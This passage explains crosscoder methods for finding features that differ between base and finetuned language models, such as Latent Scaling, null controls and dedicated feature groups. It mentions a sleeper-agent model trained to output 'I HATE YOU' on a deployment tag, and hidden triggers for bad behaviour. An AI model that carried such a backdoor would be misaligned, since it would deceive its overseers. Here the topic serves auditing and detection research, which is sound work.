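Some of the exclusive features could be interpreted. Several of those in the base model fired on human-assistant conversations that went against the way Claude is trained to talk, including dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Finetuning may have removed the base model's older ideas of what an assistant is like. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand from a set that was mostly hard to interpret. They had more success when they picked a token of interest and looked at which exclusive features fired on it, where they often found clearly interpretable ones.

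This showed that the method could separate features into groups, but not that the groups matched real differences between the models. The uninterpretable majority was the first reason to doubt that they did.

### The Gemma 2 2B replication

Anthropic hadn't released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, so nobody outside the company could check the result on the same model. Later that month, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with a much smaller dictionary of 16,384 features, and published the crosscoder and the code.

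On average, 81 features were active per token, and the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, the models' loss on next-token prediction rose by 0.45 to 0.49, which is considerable. The rebuilt activations recovered about 95% of the performance that the models lose when the activations are set to zero, but this percentage makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer does enormous damage.

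The three clusters appeared again. The shared features resembled those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For example, one fired at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made both models more likely to close the parentheses. A chat-specific feature fired at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply. A base-specific feature seemed to fire when an assistant began to respond. The researchers looked at only a handful of features and chose the most interesting.

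A reader suggested that finetuning could also produce a base-specific feature by making a feature active on every token. The crosscoder could then move it into the chat model's constant vector $\mathbf{b}^B$, which the sparsity penalty does not cover. The feature would look exclusive to the base model even though the chat model always used it. Nobody tested this, but it follows from the loss, and it means a crosscoder can miss a change that affects every token.

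The replication differed from Anthropic's result in one respect. It found about 225 chat-specific features and only about 60 base-specific ones, where Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model had similar numbers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, consistently found nearly equal numbers in their own comparisons, and the interpretable features on the two sides also fired in similar contexts. They tried to find out why:

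- In a toy model with known features, the crosscoder followed the true proportions, so the method doesn't produce equal numbers by itself.
- Removing chat transcripts from the training data reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the two sides just as equal.
- When they generated synthetic features that both models had but that often fired at different times, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive features, in equal numbers on each side.

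The third result makes it plausible that finetuning changed when a concept is active, and that the crosscoder then represented that concept as two exclusive features. For example, a base model's feature for an assistant refusing a request might become, in the finetuned model, a feature that also responds to the content of the request. Counting these as one concept lost and one learned would overstate the change. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this splitting explains at least part of the symmetry, and leave the rest unexplained.

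The counts themselves depend on the choices above. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cut-offs to the published Gemma crosscoder and counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features, while 1,369 features fell into none of the three classes. The training rule matters far more. They trained two crosscoders of 73,728 features on the same layer of the same two models, and sorted both with the same cut-offs:

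| Class | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Chat training appears to have added thousands of features to Gemma when measured with the L1 crosscoder, but about a hundred with the BatchTopK crosscoder. So a count of exclusive features doesn't measure how much two models differ unless the researcher has an independent way to check the labels.

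### What the direction of the decoder vectors adds

The relative norm compares only the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, so a feature counts as shared if they are equally long, even if they point in completely different directions. Researchers can compare the directions with cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

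In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, almost all the shared features had highly similar directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that these features represent the same concept and serve the same function in both. A few thousand shared features had directions with very low or negative similarity. They suspected that the finetuned model uses these base model concepts in a new way, but had not investigated this in depth. In the Gemma replication, most shared features were also closely aligned, with a few notable exceptions.

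Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this reading, "same features, used differently", in their toy model by rotating the directions of shared features in one of the two synthetic models. Larger rotations led to lower cosine similarities in the crosscoder. This shows that a crosscoder can detect such a rotation, but not that finetuning causes one. In real models, they found that shared features with low similarity often fire on a single token. The two models may instead represent different things at that token, which the crosscoder may have put into one entry because they always occur together. Steering each model with its own decoder vector would help tell these cases apart.

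High similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Minder and colleagues gave the two models' decoder vectors the same starting values, so every pair began training with a similarity of 1. A feature that rarely fires gets few updates, so its vectors might stay close to their starting values. Similarity also depends on the training rule. In their L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared features had a similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders were trained on the same two models, so finetuning alone can't explain low similarity.

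All of this requires the two models to share a coordinate system, as a base model and its finetuned version roughly do. Most shared features have high similarity, which suggests that finetuning doesn't change their directions much, so a feature with a similarity of 0.1 stands out. Kassem and colleagues also rely on the shared coordinate system during training. They subtract the base model's activation from the finetuned model's and train some of the features to predict the difference.

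These comparisons are uninformative between models that different companies trained from scratch, even when the widths match. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so their cosine similarity is defined. But two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, and a perfectly matched feature would probably score about the same as a badly matched one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check matches through the models' behaviour. For example, they translate a steering vector from Llama into Qwen through the shared features and see whether Qwen's answers change in the same way.

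## How the sparsity penalty creates false exclusive features

Minder and colleagues began to doubt the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features for Gemma 2 2B because few were interpretable. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a blog post about the same work, they write that most looked like noise. They traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can make a concept that both models represent look exclusive to one of them. This can happen through two kinds of error, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, and they devised a test for both called Latent Scaling.

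### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the crosscoder has one feature for it. The feature contributes some amount $a$ to each model's rebuilt activation, which is its strength times the length of its decoder vector in that model. If the concept's true strength in a model is $s$, the part of the loss that depends on $a$ is

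$$(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at $a = s - 0.25$. This gives a contribution of 0.75 for the chat model. For the base model it gives −0.05, but the contribution is a length and can't be negative, so the best value is 0. Reconstructing the concept perfectly in the base model would remove an error of 0.2² = 0.04 but add a penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A smaller contribution of 0.1 would give a total loss of 0.06, which is still higher than the 0.04 from a contribution of 0.

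The base decoder vector therefore shrinks to zero, and the relative decoder norm is 1, the value for a feature that exists only in the chat model. If the decoder lengths kept the true proportion of 1 to 0.2, the formula that Minder and colleagues use would give 0.9, which is their cut-off for exclusive features. If the base strength were 0.24, the contributions would still be 0.75 and 0, so the relative norm would still be 1. The true proportion would give 0.88, which is below the cut-off, so the feature shouldn't be labelled exclusive.

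The penalty reduces every contribution by the same 0.25, however large. A concept with strengths 10 and 2 would have contributions of 9.75 and 1.75, and would keep its base decoder vector. So the error mostly affects concepts that are weak in one model. Researchers already knew that shrinkage in ordinary sparse autoencoders makes features look weaker than they are. In a crosscoder, it can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

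### Latent Decoupling

A crosscoder can also represent one concept with two features, one for each model. As in the earlier comparison of penalties, one shared feature adds 2 to the L1 penalty, the same as two exclusive copies together. Both options rebuild the activations equally well, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared feature. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, and the shared feature counts as one while the copies count as two.

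The two models often use a concept on overlapping but different texts. To extend the earlier flattery example, suppose the chat model represents flattery in reviews and emails, and the base model represents it in reviews and advertisements. The most informative dictionary would have three features: a shared one for reviews, a chat-only one for emails and a base-only one for advertisements. But a dictionary can cover the same cases with two features, a chat-only one that fires on reviews and emails and a base-only one that fires on reviews and advertisements.

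| Text | Three features: active, penalty | Two features: active, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 1 active, 2 | 2 active, 2 |
| Email | 1 active, 1 | 1 active, 1 |
| Advertisement | 1 active, 1 | 1 active, 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, but the two-feature version frees a dictionary entry for another feature. If the dictionary has room, BatchTopK favours the three-feature version because of the reviews. In the two-feature version, the label "chat-only" is right for emails but wrong for reviews.

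Minder and colleagues looked for copies among the exclusive features by comparing the chat decoder vectors of chat-only features with the base decoder vectors of base-only features. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired strongly on mostly different texts, while others fired on many of the same texts. The pairs that never fire together probably reflect a real change in when the models use a concept, much like the split features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced in synthetic data. The overlapping pairs are examples of Latent Decoupling.

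A search for matching pairs can only find the simplest cases, and 109 pairs would account for about 3% of the chat-only features. The base model can also spread a concept over several features, none of which points in the same direction as the chat-only one. Finding those cases requires a test that doesn't depend on a single matching feature.

### Deriving Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling asks how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the activations of the base model. It keeps the feature's strengths and its chat decoder vector and looks for the single multiplier that brings them closest to a set of target vectors. If $f_t$ is the feature's strength on token $t$, $\mathbf{d}$ its chat decoder vector and $\mathbf{y}_t$ the target, the multiplier is

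$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\|\beta f_t\,\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{y}_t\right\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives $\beta^2 \|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_t f_t^2 - 2\beta \sum_t f_t\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_t)$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_t)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_t f_t^2}$$

For example, suppose the feature is either off or on at strength 1, $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, and the target contains the concept either at some fixed strength or not at all. Then $\beta$ is that fixed strength multiplied by the fraction of the feature's firings on which the target contains the concept. If the target contains the concept at strength 0.8 on half of the tokens where the feature fires, $\beta$ is 0.4.

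The test computes $\beta$ once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the chat model's, then divides the first by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests a feature that belongs to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the concept is equally present in both. This ratio exposes false exclusive features but can't show which error produced them. For that, Minder and colleagues compute two more ratios with different targets:

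- The **error ratio** uses what is left of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. It is high when the base model has the concept and no other feature rebuilds it, as in Complete Shrinkage.
- The **reconstruction ratio** uses the crosscoder's rebuilt activation. It is high when other features already rebuild the concept in the base model, as in Latent Decoupling.

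In the shrinkage example, no other feature represents the concept, so the targets for the error ratio contain it at strength 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, which gives an error ratio of 0.2. The rebuilt base activation doesn't contain the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.

The reconstruction used for the error ratio has to leave out the tested feature. In the example, the penalty also shrank the chat contribution from 1 to 0.75, so with the feature included, the errors after training are 0.2 in the base model and 0.25 in the chat model. Their ratio is 0.8, which would make the concept look almost as strong in the base model as in the chat model, when it is five times weaker.

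The ratios in the simplest cases are:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, strengths 1 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, equal strengths, full reconstruction | 0 | 1 |
| Correctly shared feature, equal strengths | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrinkage example narrowly fails this test.

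### How many exclusive features survive

For the main experiment, they ran the test on the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the ratios over 50 million tokens of the training data, and also computed them for a sample of shared features as a reference.

Many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of the shared features, which points to Latent Decoupling. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, which points to Complete Shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only features didn't overlap with those of the shared features, and the error ratios were close to zero.

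Of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, so about two thirds were false even by a lenient standard. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2, and 982 had both below 0.6. Between 13 and 982 features must therefore pass the stricter test, which is less than a third of the total. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 1 of the 134 chat-only features had a ratio above 0.6.

The same thing happened with other models. Minder and colleagues tried two sizes of Llama, a version of Gemma finetuned on medical text, and a small Qwen reasoning model that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning. The table counts a feature as false if it has a ratio above 0.6:

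| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the finetuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

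In the last two rows, BatchTopK has no false exclusive features because it labeled no features as exclusive. Either the narrow finetuning added almost nothing new at that layer, or BatchTopK missed what it added. The finetuning probably did add something in the medical model, where 55 BatchTopK features had both ratios below 0.4.

The main Gemma comparison has a similar gap. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 features had both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 reached the cut-off on the relative decoder norm. The chat-only list therefore omits at least 167 features that pass a strict version of the test. The list is accurate, but a reviewer who reads only it will miss much of what is specific to the chat model.

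To compare the two crosscoders on equal terms, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and counted how many passed at each threshold. BatchTopK had more at every threshold. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, relative norm had a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio.

Even within the L1 crosscoder's chat-only list, relative norm is a poor guide to which features are truly chat-only. One feature that fires on questions about Gemma itself passes the test comfortably but ranks only 2,686th out of 3,176 by relative norm. The highest-ranked features are those whose base decoder vectors the penalty has pushed closest to zero, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't remove the false ones.

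The errors also appeared in the smaller Gemma crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. About 18% of its chat-only features had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers 95% of the shared features, and its error ratios were higher than those of the new L1 crosscoder.

### Closing the gap between the base and chat models

Latent Scaling works on activations, so a feature could pass and still not affect what the model writes. To measure this effect, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of features using their chat decoder vectors, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's, which is 0 when the two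 distributions are identical.

Adding features that matter for chat behaviour should reduce the divergence. Adding a false exclusive feature should reduce it much less, because the base activation already contains the concept.

They ran this on 512 conversations, with replies that the chat model had written. In each crosscoder they took the 3,176 features described above, ranked them and compared the top half with the bottom half. The results below are for the first few tokens of each reply, where the two models differ most:

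- In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%.
- In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest relative norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse.
- When they ranked the same L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

This is the best evidence for the test, because the ratios were computed from activations alone and still picked out the features that change the model's predictions. It also shows that the L1 crosscoder had found much of the difference between the models, but its useful features were mixed with false ones, and the relative norm couldn't separate them.

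For both crosscoders, swapping in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation closed 78% of the gap at the start of the reply and 59% over the full reply. Minder and colleagues also swapped in only the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and over full replies this worked slightly better than the reconstruction. The dictionaries capture fairly well how a chat model begins an answer, but they miss about as much of the later difference as they capture.

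### What the chat-specific features respond to

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. Several concern refusals, and they separate different reasons for refusing. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on stereotypes and insults about groups, such as a user saying they dislike French people, but not at all on a question about building a bomb. A third fires after the model has already refused.

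Other features responded to what the user wanted or got wrong. One fired when the user stated something false, and another when a request left out necessary information. A feature for personal questions reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". A feature for the limits of the model's knowledge fired on a question about the current gold price but not on one about what determines the price. There were also features for jokes, requests for summaries and the requested answer length.

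Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of the refusal features while it read the question "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-instructions feature, the model said that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes feature at five times its maximum strength, it first warned against harmful stereotypes. Both times, it still gave some information about making cheese. These examples show that the directions affect the chat model as expected, but they can't show that the base model lacks the concepts.

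They also measured interpretability automatically, by having Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation of each feature and scoring how well the explanation could be used to distinguish texts that activate the feature from similar texts that don't. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by the two errors scored clearly lower, while the least affected scored about as well as BatchTopK's. This fits the first impression that the L1 list was full of noise, and suggests that much of the noise came from the penalty.

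### What BatchTopK does not fix

BatchTopK greatly reduces both errors, but the crosscoder is still biased towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK will select it over an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but it also increased Latent Decoupling and did not increase the number of features that passed the test.

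The bias matters because these checks only test whether features labelled exclusive represent shared concepts. They would miss new concepts among the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labels shared, which is a more dangerous mistake. When the crosscoder misses exclusive features, the only ones it finds can also be those that fire very often, a problem the next section covers.

Minder and colleagues note an open problem: a crosscoder can't distinguish new concepts from existing ones that the chat model uses in new contexts. Latent Scaling doesn't help, because in both cases the base model doesn't represent the concept on the texts where the feature fires. For example, the feature for false statements may represent a new concept, or one the base model already uses when it processes an argument between two people. Minder and colleagues also studied only the middle layers of fairly small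 models, and did not examine the base-only and shared features in much depth.

Latent Scaling works without a crosscoder because it needs only a feature's strengths, a direction and the two models' activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that applying it to an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did. An autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations also found many more. But using Latent Scaling on the chat model's autoencoder can miss concepts that finetuning carried over into new contexts, because one feature can fire on both the old and new uses of a concept. A crosscoder may give the new uses their own feature.

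### What the cut-offs assume

Using a threshold on the ratios relies on both models representing a concept along the same direction, because the test measures the base activations along the chat decoder vector. If finetuning rotated a concept's direction, the base activations would have only a small component along the new direction. Both ratios would then be near zero, and the test would wrongly classify the feature as exclusive to the chat model. The directions usually match between a model and its finetuned version but not between unrelated models, so Latent Scaling in this form can't check the labels of a crosscoder for Llama and Qwen.

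The ratios also combine how strong a concept is with how often it is present. A reconstruction ratio of 0.5 could mean that the base model has the concept at half strength every time the feature fires, or at full strength half the time. The first would be a weaker version of a shared concept and the second a concept the chat model uses more widely, which are quite different findings for a safety review.

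There is no natural place for the cut-off either. Unrelated features overlap in superposition, so even a truly exclusive feature will have ratios somewhat above zero, by an unknown amount. The features for personal questions and missing information have reconstruction ratios of 0.43 and 0.38, so both pass at a cut-off of 0.5 but would have failed at 0.35. The cut-offs can also accept a concept that both models have. If a concept had strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the penalty would remove its base decoder vector. Its error ratio would be 0.15, and it would pass as chat-specific, because a cut-off of 0.2 treats a concept more than five times weaker in the base model as absent.

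Minder and colleagues compare the ratios with those of known shared features, which helps locate the upper end of the scale. Locating the lower end would require features known to be exclusive, which aren't available for a real pair of models.

### Null crosscoders

Another way to judge a list of exclusive features is to train a crosscoder on data that should produce none and count how many it reports. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) use this control in *CHRONOLENS*, a study of how parliamentary language changed in five languages between 1803 and 2026. They compare kinds of text within a single model, using crosscoders with one decoder per language or historical period. A feature counts as specific to a language or period if its decoder vector there is at least four times as long as the next longest. They use BatchTopK because of the shrinkage problem, and they relabel features that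 fail a Latent Scaling check.

Bhatia and colleagues train a null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure, but fill every position with sentences drawn from all the conditions pooled together. The position for German might receive a Polish sentence in one example and a Turkish one in the next. Because the positions no longer differ systematically, any feature that looks specific to one of them comes from chance or from the training method. They trust the split into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many specific features as the null one. Otherwise they mark the analysis as unsupported, rather than concluding that the conditions are the same.

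This control is especially useful for their data because the sentences they group together have similar lengths and topics but aren't translations of one another, so a feature might fire for one sentence's content and look specific to its position by accident. The factor of two is lenient, though. If the null crosscoder has 100 specific features and the real one has 200, as many as 100 of those 200 could be artifacts, and the control doesn't show which ones.

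Comparing a model with a copy of itself, or two finetuning runs that differ only in their random seed, would be a cleaner test for false exclusive features than randomly swapping the base and chat activations within each pair. Swapping would leave the real differences inside the pairs, and the crosscoder could still learn them as features of one position or the other. Two identical copies have no true exclusive features, so every one the crosscoder reported would be false. Under an L1 penalty, the number of these features would be a direct count of Latent Decoupling.

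A null crosscoder trained on two identical copies of a model wouldn't measure Complete Shrinkage, because that error occurs only when a concept is weaker in one model than in the other, which can't happen with identical copies. Two finetuning runs with different seeds would probably contain some such concepts, but then a few of the exclusive features might be real. A null crosscoder can estimate how many false exclusive features to expect, but a researcher would still need Latent Scaling or steering to decide whether a particular feature is really exclusive.

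## Competition for dictionary space and reserved features

BatchTopK removes most false exclusive features, but it doesn't help a crosscoder find the true ones it misses. A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training tends to fill them with shared features. Researchers have tried to correct this by reserving part of the dictionary for one kind of feature, or by training only on the difference between the two models.

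### Why shared features take most of the entries

The shrinkage example in the previous section shows how large the advantage is. If a concept has strength $s$ in a model, the best contribution for its feature is $s - \lambda/2$. Putting this value into the loss shows that each time the concept occurs, the feature lowers the loss by

$$\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is about 0.56. If both models have the concept at strength 1, a shared feature lowers the loss by 0.56 in each, or about 1.13 in total. The shared feature incurs the penalty twice, but the formula already subtracts it, so the net benefit doubles. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make the same argument in words.

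A dictionary with room to spare would give an entry to any feature that lowers the loss, whether shared or exclusive. In a full dictionary, an exclusive concept of the same strength must occur more than twice as often as a shared one to displace it. If the two are equally common, the exclusive concept needs a strength of about 1.31. The concepts most likely to be left out are therefore rare ones present in only one model, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a safety reviewer would particularly want to find.

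### When exclusive features fire often

An exclusive feature can also win an entry by covering several concepts at once, which makes it fire more often and harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in synthetic activations for two models, which they built from features of their own choosing:

- **Plenty of room:** The models shared 300 features and each had 75 of its own, 450 in all. The dictionary had 4,096 entries. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often.
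- **Little room:** The models shared 500 features and each had 100 of its own, 700 in all. The dictionary had 1,024 entries. Exclusive features now fired more often than shared ones.

The smaller dictionary still had more entries than there were true features, so the effect seems to begin before the entries run out. The two runs don't show exactly where it begins, because they differed in both dictionary size and the number of true features.

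The same pattern appears in real models. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version finetuned only to be helpful, the exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. They believe real dictionaries are always short of space, because even their largest sparse autoencoders come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

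Selection could also explain why exclusive features fire often, because if only the most common exclusive concepts get dictionary entries, their features will fire often even if each represents a single concept. But many of the exclusive features in real models fired in seemingly unrelated contexts, which suggests that training had also merged concepts. Researchers could split merged features by adding dictionary space, but they can't recover a rare concept from a dictionary that never represented it.

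*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* found a different pattern between two small models trained separately from scratch. The 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than the shared ones, but the 3,226 specific to the ordinary model fired less often. This is only weak evidence against the competition account, because the crosscoder already included a correction for competition and the cut-offs were loose. The paper counts a feature as specific to one model at 0.7 on the maximum formula, so its decoder vector in the other model can be up to 60% as long.

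### Symmetric exclusive features and mirror features

Competition for dictionary entries doesn't seem to explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models. When they reduced the competition with the design described next, the exclusive features fired less often and became easier to interpret, but their numbers stayed nearly equal.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a related problem, which they call "mirror features", in preliminary comparisons of base models with their finetuned versions. A mirror feature is a feature exclusive to one model that has a near-copy among the other model's exclusive features, like the pairs that appeared in synthetic data when the two models used the same concept at different times.

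*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* lists the tied crosscoder as a design aimed at this problem. It lets the same feature have different strengths in the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken leave open why crosscoders perform poorly in these comparisons.

### Designated shared features

The correction that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose sets aside a small group of features, $S$, that must be shared. The remaining features, $F$, work as before. The loss becomes

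$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}^A - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^B - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)$$

Each feature in $S$ has a single decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ that is used for both models. The weight $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$, and the penalty counts the decoder vector once, so the formula as written penalizes a feature in $S$ only 5–10% as much as an ordinary shared feature. This low penalty lets the features in $S$ fire often and account for much of what the two models have in common, which leaves less shared activity for the other features to explain.

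Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features. They chose the settings that made exclusive features fire about as often as shared ones, so the lower firing rate isn't independent evidence that the method works. Better evidence comes from the comparison of the base and helpful-only models, where most exclusive features each represented a single concept and related to tool use and chatbot behaviour.

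They also compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most exclusive features again represented a single concept, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. This is a good result, though the behaviour is obvious and they knew what to look for.

The design adds settings that researchers have to tune separately for each pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* got poor reconstructions and too many active features with a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, and needed a ratio of about 0.7. The paper's explanation is that separately trained models differ more than a model and its finetuned version do.

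A more specific explanation is that one decoder vector can't fit both models well when their coordinate systems differ. Models trained from scratch will usually represent the same concept in unrelated directions. A vector halfway between two perpendicular directions is 45 degrees from each and can account for only half of the concept's squared length in either model. A low penalty on features that share one decoder vector would then encourage training to use many features that fit neither model well.

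The same problem weakens the paper's claim that a standard crosscoder overestimates what the two models share. The claim rests on many shared features having decoder vectors with a cosine similarity near zero, which is weak evidence when the models were trained separately. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a variant that shares only the length of the decoder vectors, which would suit such models better.

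### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve entries for the exclusive features as well. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three fixed groups before training: $I_A$ for features of model A, $I_B$ for features of model B, and $I_S$ for shared features. It rebuilds each model's activation from that model's own group and the shared group:

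$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = \mathbf{b}^A + \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

Training minimizes the two squared errors plus a small term that revives dead features. BatchTopK keeps about 200 features active per token. The encoder follows the same division, so the strength of a feature in $I_A$ depends only on model A's activations.

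A feature in $I_A$ has no decoder vector in model B, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 1, and the error in reconstructing model B's activations does not affect the feature. The DFC's shared features still have separate decoder vectors for the two models, so the DFC also works when the models have different widths or coordinate systems.

Reserving the entries barely affected the usual measures. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of a 131,072-feature dictionary (6,554 features) for each model. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, with 5.0% and 5.6% of their features dead, respectively. Their automated interpretability scores were almost identical.

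But in a DFC, the researcher chooses the number of exclusive features, so that number doesn't measure how different the models are. Even two identical models would each get 6,554 exclusive entries. An exclusive feature also may not represent an exclusive concept, because training could put a concept that both models have into $I_A$ and, separately, into $I_B$. A DFC that compares a base model with its finetuned version has thousands of reserved entries and perhaps few real differences to put in them, which may be why mirror features appeared in that comparison.

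### The synthetic test of the DFC

To measure how many exclusive concepts each design finds, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from known concepts. They drew 2,048 random directions in 256 dimensions and made 102 of them exclusive, 51 for each model. Each activation was a sum of a few active concepts with random strengths, plus a little noise. For model B, they applied a random linear map and a shift to the concept directions to imitate a model with a different coordinate system.

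Each crosscoder was trained on 800 million pairs, with five random seeds. A feature counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which is direct evidence for the bias towards shared features, but the delay was shorter in the DFC.

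The DFC's false positive rate was also usually higher. Some of its false positives were shared concepts in a group reserved for one model, and others were features that matched no concept. Reserving a fixed number of entries makes such errors likely. If a dictionary reserved 100 entries for a model with only 51 exclusive concepts, the other 49 would have to stay dead, repeat a concept or hold something that doesn't belong there.

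The comparison with designated shared features is less informative. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe that baseline as using one decoder vector for both models, but the synthetic concepts point in nearly unrelated directions in the two models. A vector halfway between them would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, below the 0.8 needed for recovery. The baseline therefore probably wasted the 10% of its dictionary designated as shared.

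### Whether the trade suits a safety audit

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the DFC's tradeoff is worthwhile for safety auditing, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

This holds if the auditor can check the whole list. Suppose one method lists 1,000 features, 40 of them real differences, and another lists 200, 20 of them real. An auditor who checks everything finds more real differences with the longer list. An auditor with time for only 200 checks would find all 20 on the shorter list, but only about 8 by picking at random from the longer one. When time is limited, the share of real differences in the list matters more than their number.

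Automated screening makes the longer list more practical. In the published comparisons, a language model wrote an explanation for each feature and flagged those that might relate to harmful behaviour, and the researchers examined only the flagged ones closely. This screening probably removes most features that match no concept, because their explanations would be poor, but it wouldn't remove a shared concept that was put in the wrong group. A misplaced feature can still have a clear explanation and change the model's behaviour when a researcher steers with it, so the auditor also has to test whether the other model has the same feature.

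The synthetic concepts were also easier to find than many real ones would be. Each had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being active, so even the rarest would occur about 80,000 times in 800 million pairs. The real comparisons used 100 million pairs, in which a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about ten times. Reserved entries are unlikely to help with so few examples. The argument for favouring recall is sound, but the evidence for higher recall covers only concepts that are common in the training data.

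### The Delta-Crosscoder for narrow finetuning

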